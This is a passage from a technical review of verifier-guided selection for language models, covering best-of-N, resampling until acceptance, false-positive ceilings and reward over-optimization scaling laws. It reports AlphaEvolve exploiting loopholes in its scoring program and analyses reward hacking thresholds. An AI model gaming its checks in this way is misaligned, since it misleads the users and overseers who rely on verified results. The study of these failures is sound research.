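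Accuracy falls below p only if wrong answers are more likely than correct ones to get the very highest scores. This happens if wrong answers' scores are more spread out. For example, if the Gaussian noise still has a standard deviation of 1 for correct answers but 1.5 for wrong ones, local precision peaks at 49% at a score of 1.8, then falls to 20% at a score of 4 and 5% at 5. Any extra spread in wrong answers' scores eventually has the same effect, but if it is tiny, the fall begins at scores too high for any practical search to reach.

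Wrong answers might well have more spread-out scores than correct ones. Correct solutions to a problem often resemble one another and the solutions in the verifier's training data, whereas solutions can go wrong in many strange ways. A learned verifier may score unfamiliar answers erratically, and only a few of those scores need to be very high for a wrong answer to rank first. The laundry solution that ranked first out of 1,000 in Yu and colleagues' experiments looks like an example. This explanation is still hypothetical, and one example doesn't show that unfamiliar answers caused the measured declines.

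There is better evidence that the extremes of the score distribution matter even in small searches. Iyengar estimated score distributions from a few attempts at each SWE-bench Verified issue and used them to predict best-of-N accuracy with up to 16 attempts. One forecast was 5 points too high with tails taken from the data and 7 points too low with Gaussian tails.

Local precision should be measured separately for each problem, because pooling also counts the verifier's ability to recognise easy problems, which does not help it choose between two answers to the same problem. On the same benchmark, issues that the agent solved more often also had higher average scores (correlation 0.59). When Iyengar pooled candidates from all issues, the verifier scored a correct patch above a wrong one 79% of the time, compared with 75% within single issues. High scores can therefore look reliable in pooled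 data even when the highest-scored answer to a hard problem is usually wrong.

### The same condition on the ROC curve

The ROC curve gives another way to see whether accuracy can decline. When the threshold drops slightly below a score y, the true positive rate grows in proportion to g_c(y) and the false positive rate in proportion to g_w(y). The slope of the curve at that point is therefore g_c(y) / g_w(y), and

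local precision = p · slope / (p · slope + 1 − p)

The strictest thresholds lie near the origin. If the curve is concave, meaning it never gets steeper from left to right, local precision never falls as the score rises. In the three-bin example, the slope rises from 0.58 in the top bin to 4.67 in the middle bin, then falls to 0.39 in the bottom bin, so the curve isn't concave.

Dorner and colleagues calculate best-of-N accuracy from p and this curve alone. Their formula follows from asking how a wrong answer can win. Choose one candidate and suppose that it is wrong and that a share f of wrong answers outscore it. Each of the other candidates scores lower than it with probability

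ψ(f) = (1 − p)(1 − f) + p(1 − τ(f))

where τ(f) is the true positive rate on the curve at f. All N − 1 must score lower, f is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and any of the N candidates could be the winner. So

P_N = 1 − N · (1 − p) · ∫ from 0 to 1 of ψ(f)^(N − 1) df

For a perfect verifier, τ(f) is always 1 and the formula reduces to 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is coverage. When scores are binned and the ROC curve is drawn in straight segments, the formula gives the same numbers as Iyengar's sum. Two verifiers with the same ROC curve on a problem have the same best-of-N accuracy on it, even if they work in entirely different ways. Rescaling a verifier's scores doesn't change this accuracy as long as their order stays the same.

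Dorner and colleagues also prove that accuracy never falls if the curve is concave. They conclude that when answers are simply right or wrong, over-optimization can hurt best-of-N only if the curve is not concave.

The part of the curve that matters depends on N. For N = 2, accuracy depends only on p and the area under the whole curve, which equals the probability that the verifier scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. For very large N, it depends only on p and the slope at the origin. If s is that slope, the limit is

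s · p / (s · p + 1 − p)

In the example, s = 0.58 gives the 20% in the last row of the table. The exception is a verifier that scores some correct answers higher than it ever scores a wrong one. The curve then starts above zero on the vertical axis, and accuracy approaches 100%.

A high limit requires a better verifier on hard problems. For the limit to reach 90% when p is 0.3, the highest scores must be 21 times as common among correct answers as among wrong ones. When p is 0.01, they must be 891 times as common.

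### Comparison with resampling until acceptance

Dorner and colleagues also compare best-of-N with resampling until acceptance at the same average number of samples. A threshold with rates τ and f accepts a share τp + f(1 − p) of candidates. The average number of samples is one divided by that share, and accuracy equals the precision at that threshold. They spend more computation by making the threshold stricter. Unlike allowing more attempts at a fixed threshold, this can lower accuracy. In the three-bin example, accepting the middle and top bins gives 66.3% accuracy after an average of 3.3 samples, which is higher than the accuracy of best-of-N at any N. Accepting only the top bin gives 20% accuracy after an average of 400 samples.

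When the ROC curve is concave, resampling is at least as accurate as best-of-N for the same average number of samples. For example, with a perfect verifier and p = 0.25, resampling takes four attempts on average and always ends with a correct answer. Best-of-4 finds a correct answer only 68.4% of the time because it always draws exactly four samples, even when the first is right or all four are wrong.

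For an imperfect verifier, the proof compares the score thresholds in best-of-N and resampling. In best-of-N, a candidate wins if it beats the highest score among the other N − 1, so the threshold varies from draw to draw. On average, it rejects a share (N − 1)/N of candidates. Resampling with an average of N attempts rejects exactly that share every time. When the curve is concave, the varying threshold lets in more wrong answers when it is low than it keeps out when it is high.

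The advantage of resampling over best-of-N disappears as computation grows, because both methods approach the same limit, set by the slope at the origin. Best-of-N is also easier to run, so the case for resampling is strongest when each sample takes a lot of computation and the total budget is small.

Dorner and colleagues cautiously suggest that an imperfect verifier might limit trained models in the same way it limits resampling. They consider reinforcement learning that rewards a model for every answer the verifier accepts and penalises it for moving away from its original distribution. As the penalty shrinks to zero, the optimal model produces the same distribution of answers as resampling with that verifier. This result describes the exact optimum for a single question, which real training might not reach.

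### Why small searches do not predict large ones

Dorner and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions about the verifier, an accuracy curve measured up to N = 100 cannot be extended to N = 1,000. For example, suppose that p is 0.3 and the ROC curve changes only at the strictest thresholds, those that fewer than 1 in 7,000 wrong answers pass. If no correct answer passes these thresholds after the change, accuracy shifts by at most one percentage point at any N up to 100, but eventually falls to zero as N grows. If the change instead lets some correct answers outscore every wrong one, accuracy eventually rises to 100%.

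If the accuracy curve is concave, accuracy cannot decline as the search widens, so the accuracy measured so far is a lower bound for larger searches. Concavity gives no useful upper bound, though, because the same early results can be consistent with either a plateau or an eventual climb to 100%.

These proofs use verifiers designed to make extrapolation fail, and accuracy with real verifiers may be easier to predict. In Iyengar's SWE-bench Verified experiment, a power-law curve fitted to at most six attempts per issue predicted best-of-N accuracy up to 16 attempts with an average error of 1.6 points, compared with 3.3 points for the forecast from estimated score distributions. But 16 attempts is few enough that a rare group of highly scored wrong answers could easily have no effect on the results.

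### Tests on GSM8K and MATH-500

Dorner and colleagues tested their theory with open models from the Qwen3 and Llama families as both generators and verifiers. Each verifier reasoned about an answer and then scored it from 0 to 10. The researchers usually averaged five scores per answer to get a finer scale.

For a few individual questions, the team sampled and scored 1,000 answers, estimated the ROC curve from them, and compared the predicted accuracies with simulated runs. On one GSM8K question, with the small Qwen3-1.7B as generator, the verifiers gave almost identical best-of-N accuracy up to N = 3 and then diverged. On another, with Llama-3.2-3B as generator, resampling beat best-of-N for both verifiers at the same number of samples, even though one verifier's ROC curve was not fully concave. The predictions for that question were within one percentage point of the simulated accuracies.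 The close match confirms the algebra but is only weak evidence that the method can forecast accuracy, because the team used the same 1,000 answers to estimate the curves and run the simulations.

The more informative tests used all the questions in GSM8K and MATH-500, again with Qwen3-1.7B as the generator, and with Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B as the verifiers. Resampling was capped at 25 attempts, and a question counted as wrong if the verifier accepted none of them. On both datasets, resampling did better than best-of-N at small budgets, and best-of-N caught up at larger ones. On GSM8K, the two verifiers performed equally well at small budgets, but a noticeable gap opened at larger ones, so a trial with few samples would have missed the difference.

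These experiments were not well suited to finding a decline. If the verifier gives whole-number scores, an average of five scores has only 51 possible values. In the tests on single questions, resampling often stopped after a few samples even when it accepted only the maximum score, so perfect scores must have been common. Best-of-N then soon chooses at random among many answers tied at the maximum score, and its accuracy levels off at the fraction of those answers that are correct. A reward model that outputs a continuous score almost never produces ties, so a larger search can keep finding rarer answers with higher scores.

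### Selection as transport between distributions

*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* analyses verifiers that only accept or reject. It treats selection as moving probability from the generator's distribution of answers to a more accurate target distribution. A bound, β, limits how far the target can differ from the generator's distribution. The paper calls this bound "coverage", but it doesn't measure the chance that one of the N candidates is correct. If the generator answers correctly with probability p, a target that contains only correct answers needs β to be at least 1/p, which is 10 when p is 10%.

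The paper measures sub-optimality, the gap between the target's accuracy and the accuracy that a selection method achieves. As β grows, the gap passes through three stages:

- While β is small, the gap widens roughly with the square root of β, because the target improves faster than the selection method.
- At intermediate values, the gap can narrow if the verifier is accurate enough and accepts no more answers than are actually correct.
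- Once β is large, the gap stays constant at (1 − p) × (1 − p(τ − f)/s), where s is the share of candidates that the verifier accepts.

The constant simplifies to the share of accepted answers that are wrong. For a verifier with τ = 90% and f = 5% on a problem with p = 10%, it is one third, which matches the 67% precision found earlier for the same verifier. In this analysis, the gap can widen without accuracy falling, because the target also changes. In the first stage, the selection method becomes more accurate whenever τ is greater than f.

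Simulations with Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-14B, averaged over 5,000 runs, followed the predicted stages. The bin formula explains why the best-of-N gap also shrank as N grew with an imperfect verifier. A verifier that only accepts or rejects has two bins, and the accepted bin has the higher precision whenever τ exceeds f. Best-of-N accuracy therefore cannot fall on any problem where such a verifier does better than chance. Accuracy can fall only if the verifier has at least three score levels or is worse than chance on some problems.

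## The limit on resampling until a solution passes

On any one problem, resampling until acceptance levels off at the verifier's precision, however many attempts the user allows.

### Success after N attempts

Take a problem that the generator solves with probability p, and a verifier with true positive rate τ and false positive rate f. One attempt gives an answer that is both correct and accepted with probability a = τp. It gives an accepted answer of either kind with probability s = a + f(1 − p). For the system to submit a correct answer on attempt k, the verifier must reject the first k − 1 answers and then accept a correct one, which has probability (1 − s)^(k − 1) · a. Adding these probabilities over attempts 1 to N gives the chance of success:

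S_N = (a/s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N)

Here 1 − (1 − s)^N is the probability that the verifier accepts something within N attempts, and a/s is the precision. Only the probability of acceptance depends on N. It rises towards 1 as N grows, so the probability of success rises towards a/s and never falls.

Iyengar proves the formula for a system that draws all N samples and submits a random one of those the verifier accepts. Stopping at the first accepted sample gives the same accuracy, because the samples are independent and arrive in random order, so the first accepted answer is as likely to be correct as any other. In Iyengar's simulations on CodeContests, stopping early matched the success of a fixed sampling plan and used 5–25% less of the budget.

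The table applies the formula to the verifier from the earlier examples, with τ = 90% and f = 5%.

| N | Success, p = 10% | Coverage, p = 10% | Success, p = 1% | Coverage, p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0% | 10.0% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 34.4% | 41.0% | 4.0% | 4.9% |
| 20 | 63.0% | 87.8% | 10.8% | 18.2% |
| 100 | 66.7% | about 100% | 15.3% | 63.4% |
| 1,000 | 66.7% | about 100% | 15.4% | about 100% |

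On the harder problem, the success rate has almost stopped rising by 100 attempts, although there is still a 37% chance that the generator hasn't produced a correct answer. By then the verifier has almost certainly accepted an answer, probably a wrong one.

False positives matter much less with few attempts. Iyengar shows that they lower the success rate after N attempts by at most N · f · (1 − p). If f is 0.1%, the loss over ten attempts is less than one percentage point.

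Over a whole set of problems, the ceiling is the average of the ceilings on the individual problems, so it depends on how the verifier's errors are spread across them. Suppose p is 20% on every problem and the verifier never rejects a correct answer. If it accepts 10% of wrong answers on every problem, the ceiling is 71%. If it accepts every wrong answer on a tenth of the problems and none on the rest, the average false positive rate is still 10%, but the ceiling is 92%. Real tests can be closer to the uneven case. On CodeContests, Iyengar found that the public tests accepted no wrong programs for most tasks and many for a few. Average accuracy can then keep rising long after some problems have reached their ceilings, because accuracy on the others is still climbing towards 100%.

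### False negatives and false positives

With no false positives, s equals a and the ceiling is 100%. False negatives then only make the search longer. At p = 10%, reaching 95% success takes 32 attempts if the verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 66 if it accepts 45%.

False negatives reduce accuracy most when the generator gets only one attempt. At N = 1 the formula gives S_1 = τp, which is lower than the generator's own accuracy, p. Iyengar reports that a coding agent resolved 32.5% of issues on SWE-bench Verified with a single unchecked attempt. When a judge model had to approve the patch first, the agent resolved 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct patches and the agent could not try again.

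False negatives can block success entirely if the verifier rejects every correct answer the generator writes. Stroebl and colleagues mention this possibility and say it is unclear whether it arises in practice. A rigid answer checker could come close. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* describes a widely used checker for GSM8K that looks for the words "The answer is" followed by a number, and marks many correct solutions wrong because they end differently. Resampling gets past this checker only if the generator sometimes uses those words.

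In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) prove that false positives cap the accuracy of best-of-N when the verifier can only accept or reject. They conclude that false negatives only delay convergence.

That conclusion holds only if f is zero. Most verifiers make both kinds of error, and the ceiling can also be written as

a/s = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p) · (f/τ))

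so it depends on the ratio of f to τ. At p = 10% and f = 5%, lowering τ from 90% to 45% lowers the ceiling from 67% to 50%, exactly as doubling f would.

Resampling until a step passes can reverse the ranking of two verifiers. Agrawal and colleagues list error rates for several process reward models on PRMBench, a test of how well verifiers judge single steps. Qwen-PRM-7B accepted 95% of the correct steps and 69% of the wrong ones, while GenPRM-7B accepted 52% and 26%. Qwen-PRM-7B scores higher on the benchmark overall, 65.5 to 50.5. But if half of the candidate steps are correct, and a step is resampled until the verifier accepts it, the accepted step would be correct 58% of the time with Qwen-PRM-7B and 67% of the time with GenPRM-7B.

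### Weak models and GPT-4o on programming tasks

Stroebl and colleagues tested whether a weak model can match a strong one by resampling. They used HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python tasks with few tests, and HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which contain the same tasks with many more tests. They used the original tests as the verifier and the extended tests as the ground truth, so a false positive was a program that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones.

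The models ranged from older ones such as CodeGen and Vicuna-7B to the Llama 3.1 family and GPT-4o. The team had at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+. They drew 1,000 per task on HumanEval+ from Command Light, a weak Cohere model, because so many tasks had no passing program. A substantial fraction of tasks still had none, so the team gave upper and lower bounds that count those tasks as all correct or all incorrect, respectively.

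If a model resamples until a program passes the original tests, its accuracy with unlimited attempts equals the probability that a passing program is correct. This limit, calculated for each model, rose almost in a straight line with the model's accuracy on single samples. For many of the weaker models, it was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy on one unchecked sample, so no number of attempts would let them match it.

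The ceiling formula shows how this happens. Suppose that a strong model solves a problem on 85% of tries, and that the tests accept all correct programs and 5% of wrong ones. A weak model that solves the problem on 20% of tries has a ceiling of 83%, so it stays behind the strong model's first try. At 22% it would just catch up. (The false positive rate also varies with the generator, which a later section covers.)

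Poor tests account for most of the gap. When Stroebl and colleagues kept only the tasks on which less than 90% of passing programs were correct, the relationship between a model's accuracy and its ceiling became more pronounced. These were 70 of the 150 HumanEval+ tasks in their analysis and 128 of the 321 MBPP+ tasks. The ceiling depends on both the generator and the tests, so a weak model that cannot match GPT-4o with these tests might do so with better ones. The experiment used tests written by people. Someone who wants a new program usually has no tests and would have to generate them, which could add false negatives and more false positives.

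Stroebl and colleagues assume that a program is correct if it passes all the extended tests, and point out that if some passing programs are wrong, every gap they report is too small. That is true of each model's gap, but it doesn't follow that the differences between models are also too small, because GPT-4o's programs might contain as many undetected bugs as the weaker models' programs, or more.

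The extended tests could also be too strict. The team found 28 MBPP+ tasks on which every program that passed the original tests failed the extended ones. The main cause was a bug that crashed the checker on very large numbers. They removed those tasks, but their criterion would not catch a bug that affected only some programs. They also removed 29 MBPP+ and 14 HumanEval+ tasks on which some programs passed the extended tests but failed the original ones, and report that this made no significant difference.

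Some of the false positives that Stroebl and colleagues examined by hand were clearly wrong, such as a program that was supposed to sort a list of number words but dropped the duplicates. Others were more debatable. One program wrote out a sequence of numbers correctly but ran out of time on large inputs, and another raised an error on an empty list when the tests expected an empty list back. Stroebl and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks are often ambiguous about such cases. They expect the ambiguity to affect weak and strong models alike but did not test this.

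False positives also tended to have worse style. In a separate experiment on HumanEval+, the team asked models to follow one style rule at a time. The rules set a naming convention for variables, limited the length of lines or functions, or required a comment on every line. The team drew 50 programs per task for each model and rule. Across all models and rules, programs that passed only the original tests broke the style rules more often than programs that passed all the tests. This is a correlation, and samples that go wrong in one way may simply tend to go wrong in others. Still, a user who resamples with weak tests should expect untidy code as well as bugs.

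### When a wrong answer costs more than no answer

Stroebl and colleagues give a system 1 point for a correct program and 0 if no program passes the tests within K attempts. The system loses 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 points for a wrong program that passes, depending on how harmful a hidden bug would be. Under this reward, the best K is often below 10, even if computation is free.

The team used 200 programs per HumanEval task, shuffled their order 1,000 times and averaged the reward at each limit K. When the penalty for a false positive was four times the reward for a correct answer, the best K was at most 5 for all four models in the main comparison, which were from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. When the penalty was high enough, the best K was zero.

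Such a peak could not occur on a single problem. If a false positive loses c points, an attempt is worth making only if the precision is higher than c / (1 + c), which is 50% when c is 1, 80% when it is 4 and 89% when it is 8. The precision on one problem is the same at every attempt, so the user should either keep going until something passes or never start. The best number of attempts is finite because the user faces a mixture of easy and hard problems and can't tell which kind a given problem is. The system solves most easy problems within an attempt or two, so if the tests have rejected several programs, the problem is probably hard, and the next program to pass is more likely to be a false positive.

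The paper's appendix models this with two kinds of task, using values measured for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval+. Easy tasks are 58% of the total, and the language model solves them on 87% of tries. It solves hard tasks on 13% of tries. The tests accept every correct program and 25% of wrong ones. The probability that the task is hard rises from 42% to 83% after one rejection and to 97% after two. The table follows from those values.

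| Attempts allowed | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Reward, c = 1 | Reward, c = 2 | Reward, c = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% | 33.1% | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 64.4% | 17.2% | 18.4% | 0.47 | 0.30 | −0.04 |
| 3 | 67.2% | 21.1% | 11.7% | 0.46 | 0.25 | −0.17 |
| 10 | 71.4% | 28.0% | 0.6% | 0.43 | 0.15 | −0.41 |
| No limit | 71.6% | 28.4% | 0% | 0.43 | 0.15 | −0.42 |

The share of correct answers rises with the number of attempts throughout the table. The reward peaks at two attempts if the penalty for a false positive is 1 point, and at one attempt if it is 2 or 4. From the third attempt onwards, each attempt turns more blanks into wrong answers than into right ones. A benchmark that gives blanks and wrong answers the same score would show only the rise in correct answers.

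The size of the penalty therefore decides the result, and Stroebl and colleagues give no evidence of its size in any real deployment. They suggest that a high penalty suits code in which a bug could become a security hole. The result also varies between models for reasons they could not identify. With more attempts, the share of false positives among passing programs rose steeply for Llama 3.1 70B but much more gradually for the Code Llama and Command families. When the penalty was small, the best number of attempts was much higher for those two families.

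### Flipping a verifier's verdicts

Real verifiers differ in many ways besides their errors, so comparing them rarely isolates the effect of those errors. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, instead corrupted a single verifier in steps. OLMo-2-0425-1B, an open model with one billion parameters, wrote 32 answers to each of 512 GSM8K questions. The verifier began as a program that compares each final answer with the known solution, so its verdicts were essentially perfect. Hou then inverted a random share of the verdicts and ran best-of-32 on the same answers each time.

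With pass-or-fail verdicts, best-of-32 amounts to choosing among the accepted answers, so the formula applies. Flipping a share ε of the verdicts gives τ = 1 − ε and f = ε. The table compares the measured accuracy with two predictions. The first sets p to 20.9%, the generator's single-sample accuracy, for every question. The second lets p vary between questions according to a beta distribution whose spread is chosen to match the measured coverage.

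| Verdicts flipped | Measured accuracy | Formula, same p for all | Formula, p varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.2% | 99.9% | 77.2% (matched) |
| 10% | 53.1% | 70.4% | about 52% |
| 30% | 28.7% | 38.1% | about 32% |
| 50% | 21.1% | 20.9% | 20.9% |

The formula overshoots badly if it assumes all questions are equally hard, but comes within about three points if p varies across questions. With 512 questions, each measurement has a standard error of about two points, so the remaining differences could be noise.

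Nearly all of the accuracy lost at 10% comes from wrong answers that the verifier now accepts. If it rejected 10% of correct answers but accepted no wrong ones, the formula would give about 76%, compared with 77.2% for a perfect verifier. The loss is greatest on questions the generator rarely solves. If one answer in 32 is correct, the corrupted verifier accepts about three wrong answers for each correct one, and the system submits the right answer less than a quarter of the time.

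Majority voting reached 45.5% on the same answers, which was worse than selection with 10% of verdicts flipped but much better than selection with 30% flipped. Hou also tried a verifier that checked only whether an answer had the required format, and it reached 21.3%, about the same as picking an answer at random. In a separate test with the same prompt, 94% of the model's answers had the right format, including virtually all of the correct ones and about 93% of the wrong ones, so a format check barely separates correct answers from wrong ones.

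The same corrupted verdicts did much less harm when Hou used them to train the model by reinforcement learning. Training with exact verdicts raised accuracy on the GSM8K test set from 18.3% to 44.4%. With 10% of verdicts flipped, two training runs reached 42.1% and 45.9%. Correct answers still earn more reward on average when some verdicts are wrong, and training averages over thousands of answers, whereas selection depends on one verdict for each candidate. But Hou trained with exact verdicts only once. The runs also lasted only 80 steps, so they don't test the suggestion by Dorner and colleagues that an imperfect verifier limits a fully optimised model as it limits resampling.

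Random flips may also be less harmful than a trained verifier's errors. A learned reward model may overrate a particular kind of wrong answer, and the generator may produce that kind repeatedly on the same problem. Hou notes that the results might not carry over to such correlated errors.

### Formal and numerical checkers

A formal proof checker has a false positive rate of zero, so its ceiling is 100%, but a valid proof is of little use if the formal statement is wrong. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a benchmark of mathematical problems written in a formal language, calls such a statement a misformalization and classifies it by where the mistake arose:

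- The original problem is clear, and the person who formalized it translated it wrongly.
- The original problem is accurate but leaves out details, and the formal version fills them in wrongly.
- The original wording does not say what its author intended.

More samples cannot fix any of these flaws, and selection can make the problem worse. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 formal statements are flawed in a way that makes them easy, and that a system proves 90% of those and 2% of the 950 sound ones. It then produces 45 proofs of flawed statements and 19 of sound ones, so about 70% of its verified results are for flawed statements. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is the same as for precision on a hard problem. The benchmark's maintainers periodically run AI systems on the statements, and a run can end in a revised statement instead of a solved problem. Repeated attempts to formalize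 Problem 978, from the list of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, led to a refinement of the original problem.

Erdős Problem 728 is an example of an ambiguous question. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), Kevin Barreto announced in January 2026 that Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, had proved it. The wording on the Erdős problems website was vague at the time, and the proof settled a version that might not have been the intended one. A day after the announcement, once people had noticed the mismatch and forum participants had agreed on the intended version, Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether the argument could be extended to it. The write-up now describes the problem as fully resolved.

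*LeanMarathon* (2026), which describes a system for translating research papers into the formal language Lean, cites a Google DeepMind finding that only 6.5% of 200 graded candidate solutions to Erdős problems were "meaningfully correct". *LeanMarathon* argues that a complete Lean proof solves this reliability problem. Such a proof does rule out invalid arguments, but someone still has to check that the Lean theorem states the intended problem.

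Numerical checkers have a different weakness. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and a scoring program keeps the better ones. They observed a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited loopholes in the scoring program instead of finding genuine solutions. One source of loopholes was checking a condition that must hold everywhere, such as a function being positive, at only a finite set of points. For example, cos(200πx) equals 1 at every multiple of 0.01, so a check at those points would find it positive, but it falls to −1 halfway between them. Another source was using answers from cheap language models in the scoring.

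The precision formula understates this risk because it holds f, the false positive rate, constant across attempts. AlphaEvolve builds new programs from the ones that scored well, so once a program exploits a loophole, its descendants are likely to exploit it too, and f can rise as the search continues.

A careful numerical checker can err toward rejecting valid solutions instead of accepting invalid ones. *New certified lower bounds for the moving sofa problem* (2026) re-examined a published record for the largest solid that can pass through a winding three-dimensional corridor. The checker divides space into a grid and certifies a minimum volume. With tight limits on the motion, it certified 1.8179 for the record path, which supports the published claim of at least 1.81. With looser limits and the same grid, it certified only 1.7701. A division by zero also made it report a volume of 0 for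 any path with a step that involved no rotation. These false negatives could lead someone to reject a valid record, but a finer calculation or a bug fix can recover it.

A formal proof can sometimes replace a numerical check. For Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, AlphaEvolve found a construction in three dimensions, the reasoning system Deep Think wrote a proof of its size, and AlphaProof translated that proof into Lean. Georgiev and colleagues say this worked only because the proof was simple enough and Lean's mathematical library already contained every step it needed. In four dimensions, the proof involved elliptic curves and was too difficult for AlphaProof, so Georgiev and colleagues checked it by hand.

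## Predicting the sample count at which accuracy peaks

If accuracy rises and then falls as the number of samples N grows, a user would like to know the best N without sampling past it. Researchers have tried both fitting a formula to the whole curve and calculating the peak from a set of answers whose quality is already known.

### A formula for best-of-N

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) gave the first such formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgments to trace a whole curve would have been expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of people. For each pair of answers, it marked the one it scored higher. The team trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons to serve as verifiers. They then ran best-of-N with each verifier and recorded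 the gold model's score for the winning answer.

They measured the amount of search by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over answers drawn from a new distribution, of the logarithm of how much likelier each answer is there than in the original distribution. For best-of-N it depends only on N, as long as no two answers tie:

KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N

The formula uses the distance d, the square root of the KL divergence. If the generator's average gold score is set to zero, the gold score after best-of-N is

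R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α and β are constants fitted for each verifier. The first term is the benefit of searching and the second is the damage, which grows faster. The peak is at d = α/2β, and its height is α²/4β. (One caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

The table uses invented constants, α = 1 and β = 0.25, which put the peak at d = 2.

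| N | KL | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 0.998 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Because d grows slowly with N, a small error in the constants changes the predicted N a lot. If the estimate of α/2β is 10% too high, the predicted peak moves from 147 samples to about 340, and if it is 10% too low, to about 70. Using either of these values of N loses only 1% of the gain, because the curve is nearly flat around its peak. The formula therefore predicts how much a search can gain much more accurately than it predicts the best N.

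Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing data up to N = 1,000, then ran best-of-N with up to 60,000 samples and found that it predicted the results well. This is good evidence that the formula extrapolates in their setting, but Dorner and colleagues proved that no such extrapolation is safe for verifiers in general. The formula's value also falls without limit as d grows, while accuracy cannot fall below zero, so for right-or-wrong answers the formula could describe only part of the curve.

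The formula describes averages over many prompts, so a single prompt may not follow it. On the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", one verifier chose "A sponge" at N = 10 (gold score 0.48), a sentence about a tornado at N = 100 (−0.34) and a definition of a pothole at N = 30,000 (0.55). The gold model scored the pothole definition above the correct answer, so it judges at least this riddle poorly. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out any mismatch between the gold labels and what people want.

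### What the constants depend on

Both constants changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the verifier's parameter count, and β shrank as the verifier grew. Gao and colleagues could therefore predict the peak score for verifiers of different sizes. They think β mostly reflects answers unlike those the verifier trained on, and that ordinary noise in the verifier's scores affects α.

Training on more comparisons raised gold scores and reduced their decline, but the constants followed no clear trend. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, verifiers of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the same data barely helped. Error on held-out comparisons was 0.686 after one pass over 2,000 comparisons and 0.684 after four (guessing gives 0.693), while one pass over 8,000 comparisons lowered it to 0.655. There was also weak evidence that two verifiers with the same held-out error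 hold up equally well under selection at N = 1,000, whatever their size and training data. If that is right, held-out error, which is easy to measure, helps predict a verifier's curve.

Gao and colleagues found that the gold score peaked at almost the same KL for generators with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, even though the larger one started higher and gained less. They compared only two sizes from one model family, so the result may not generalise.

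Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, re-examined the effect of training data with a larger gold model of 70 billion parameters. They trained verifiers of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then ran best-of-N on 128 new prompts with up to 8,192 answers each. The height of the peak grew as a constant plus a multiple of √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest verifier, this fit explained 99.2% of the variation in peak height and a fit to log M explained 99.0%, too close to distinguish the two from that verifier alone. Fits to √M (80.3%) and M (57.1%) were clearly worse. Under either of the better fits, the peak rises slowly with more data, since going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by only 40%.

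Aouad and colleagues also recommend how far to search, saying that the KL should grow like log(sM), where s is the share of the possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. This is hard to turn into a value of N because the limits in their proofs are far apart. Search can benefit from a KL of up to about log(s√(2M)) with some verifier, and cannot benefit beyond log(1 + 2sM) with any verifier. If 10,000 comparisons all bear on a prompt, those limits correspond to about 380 and 54,000 samples. Their theory does not explain the decline either, because the verifier in their proofs scores each answer at its expected quality given the data, and searching harder with such a verifier never lowers expected quality. In the experiments, they fitted the height of each peak, not the N at which it occurred.

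KL is also a poor measure for comparing methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-N to reach the same effect, and they needed a different formula for it, d(α − β log d). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied that formula to methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgments in place of gold scores. The formula fitted well, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well, so it remained unclear which was right.

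### The hacking threshold

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) analyze the curve without assuming a formula for it. They replace each verifier score with its percentile u, the share of the generator's answers that score lower, and write r(u) for the average true reward of answers at that percentile. If answers are either right or wrong, r(u) is the local precision at u, and the expected true reward is selection accuracy.

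The percentile of the best of N answers has density N · u^(N − 1), so the expected true reward is

f(N) = ∫ from 0 to 1 of r(u) · N · u^(N − 1) du

Khalaf and colleagues call the N beyond which f falls, while the verifier's own score keeps rising, the hacking threshold. Treating N as continuous and setting the slope of f to zero gives the condition that fixes it:

∫ from 0 to 1 of r(u) · (1 + N ln u) · u^(N − 1) du = 0

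The factor (1 + N ln u) is negative below the percentile e^(−1/N) and positive above it, so raising N slightly shifts probability from the lower percentiles to the higher ones. At the threshold sample count, the reward lost below that percentile equals the reward gained above it.

Suppose that r(u) = u − ½u^50. For most of the range, a higher-scored answer is more likely to be correct, and the share correct reaches 92% near the 94th percentile. It then drops to 50% at the very top. The expected true reward is

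f(N) = N/(N + 1) − N/(2(N + 50))

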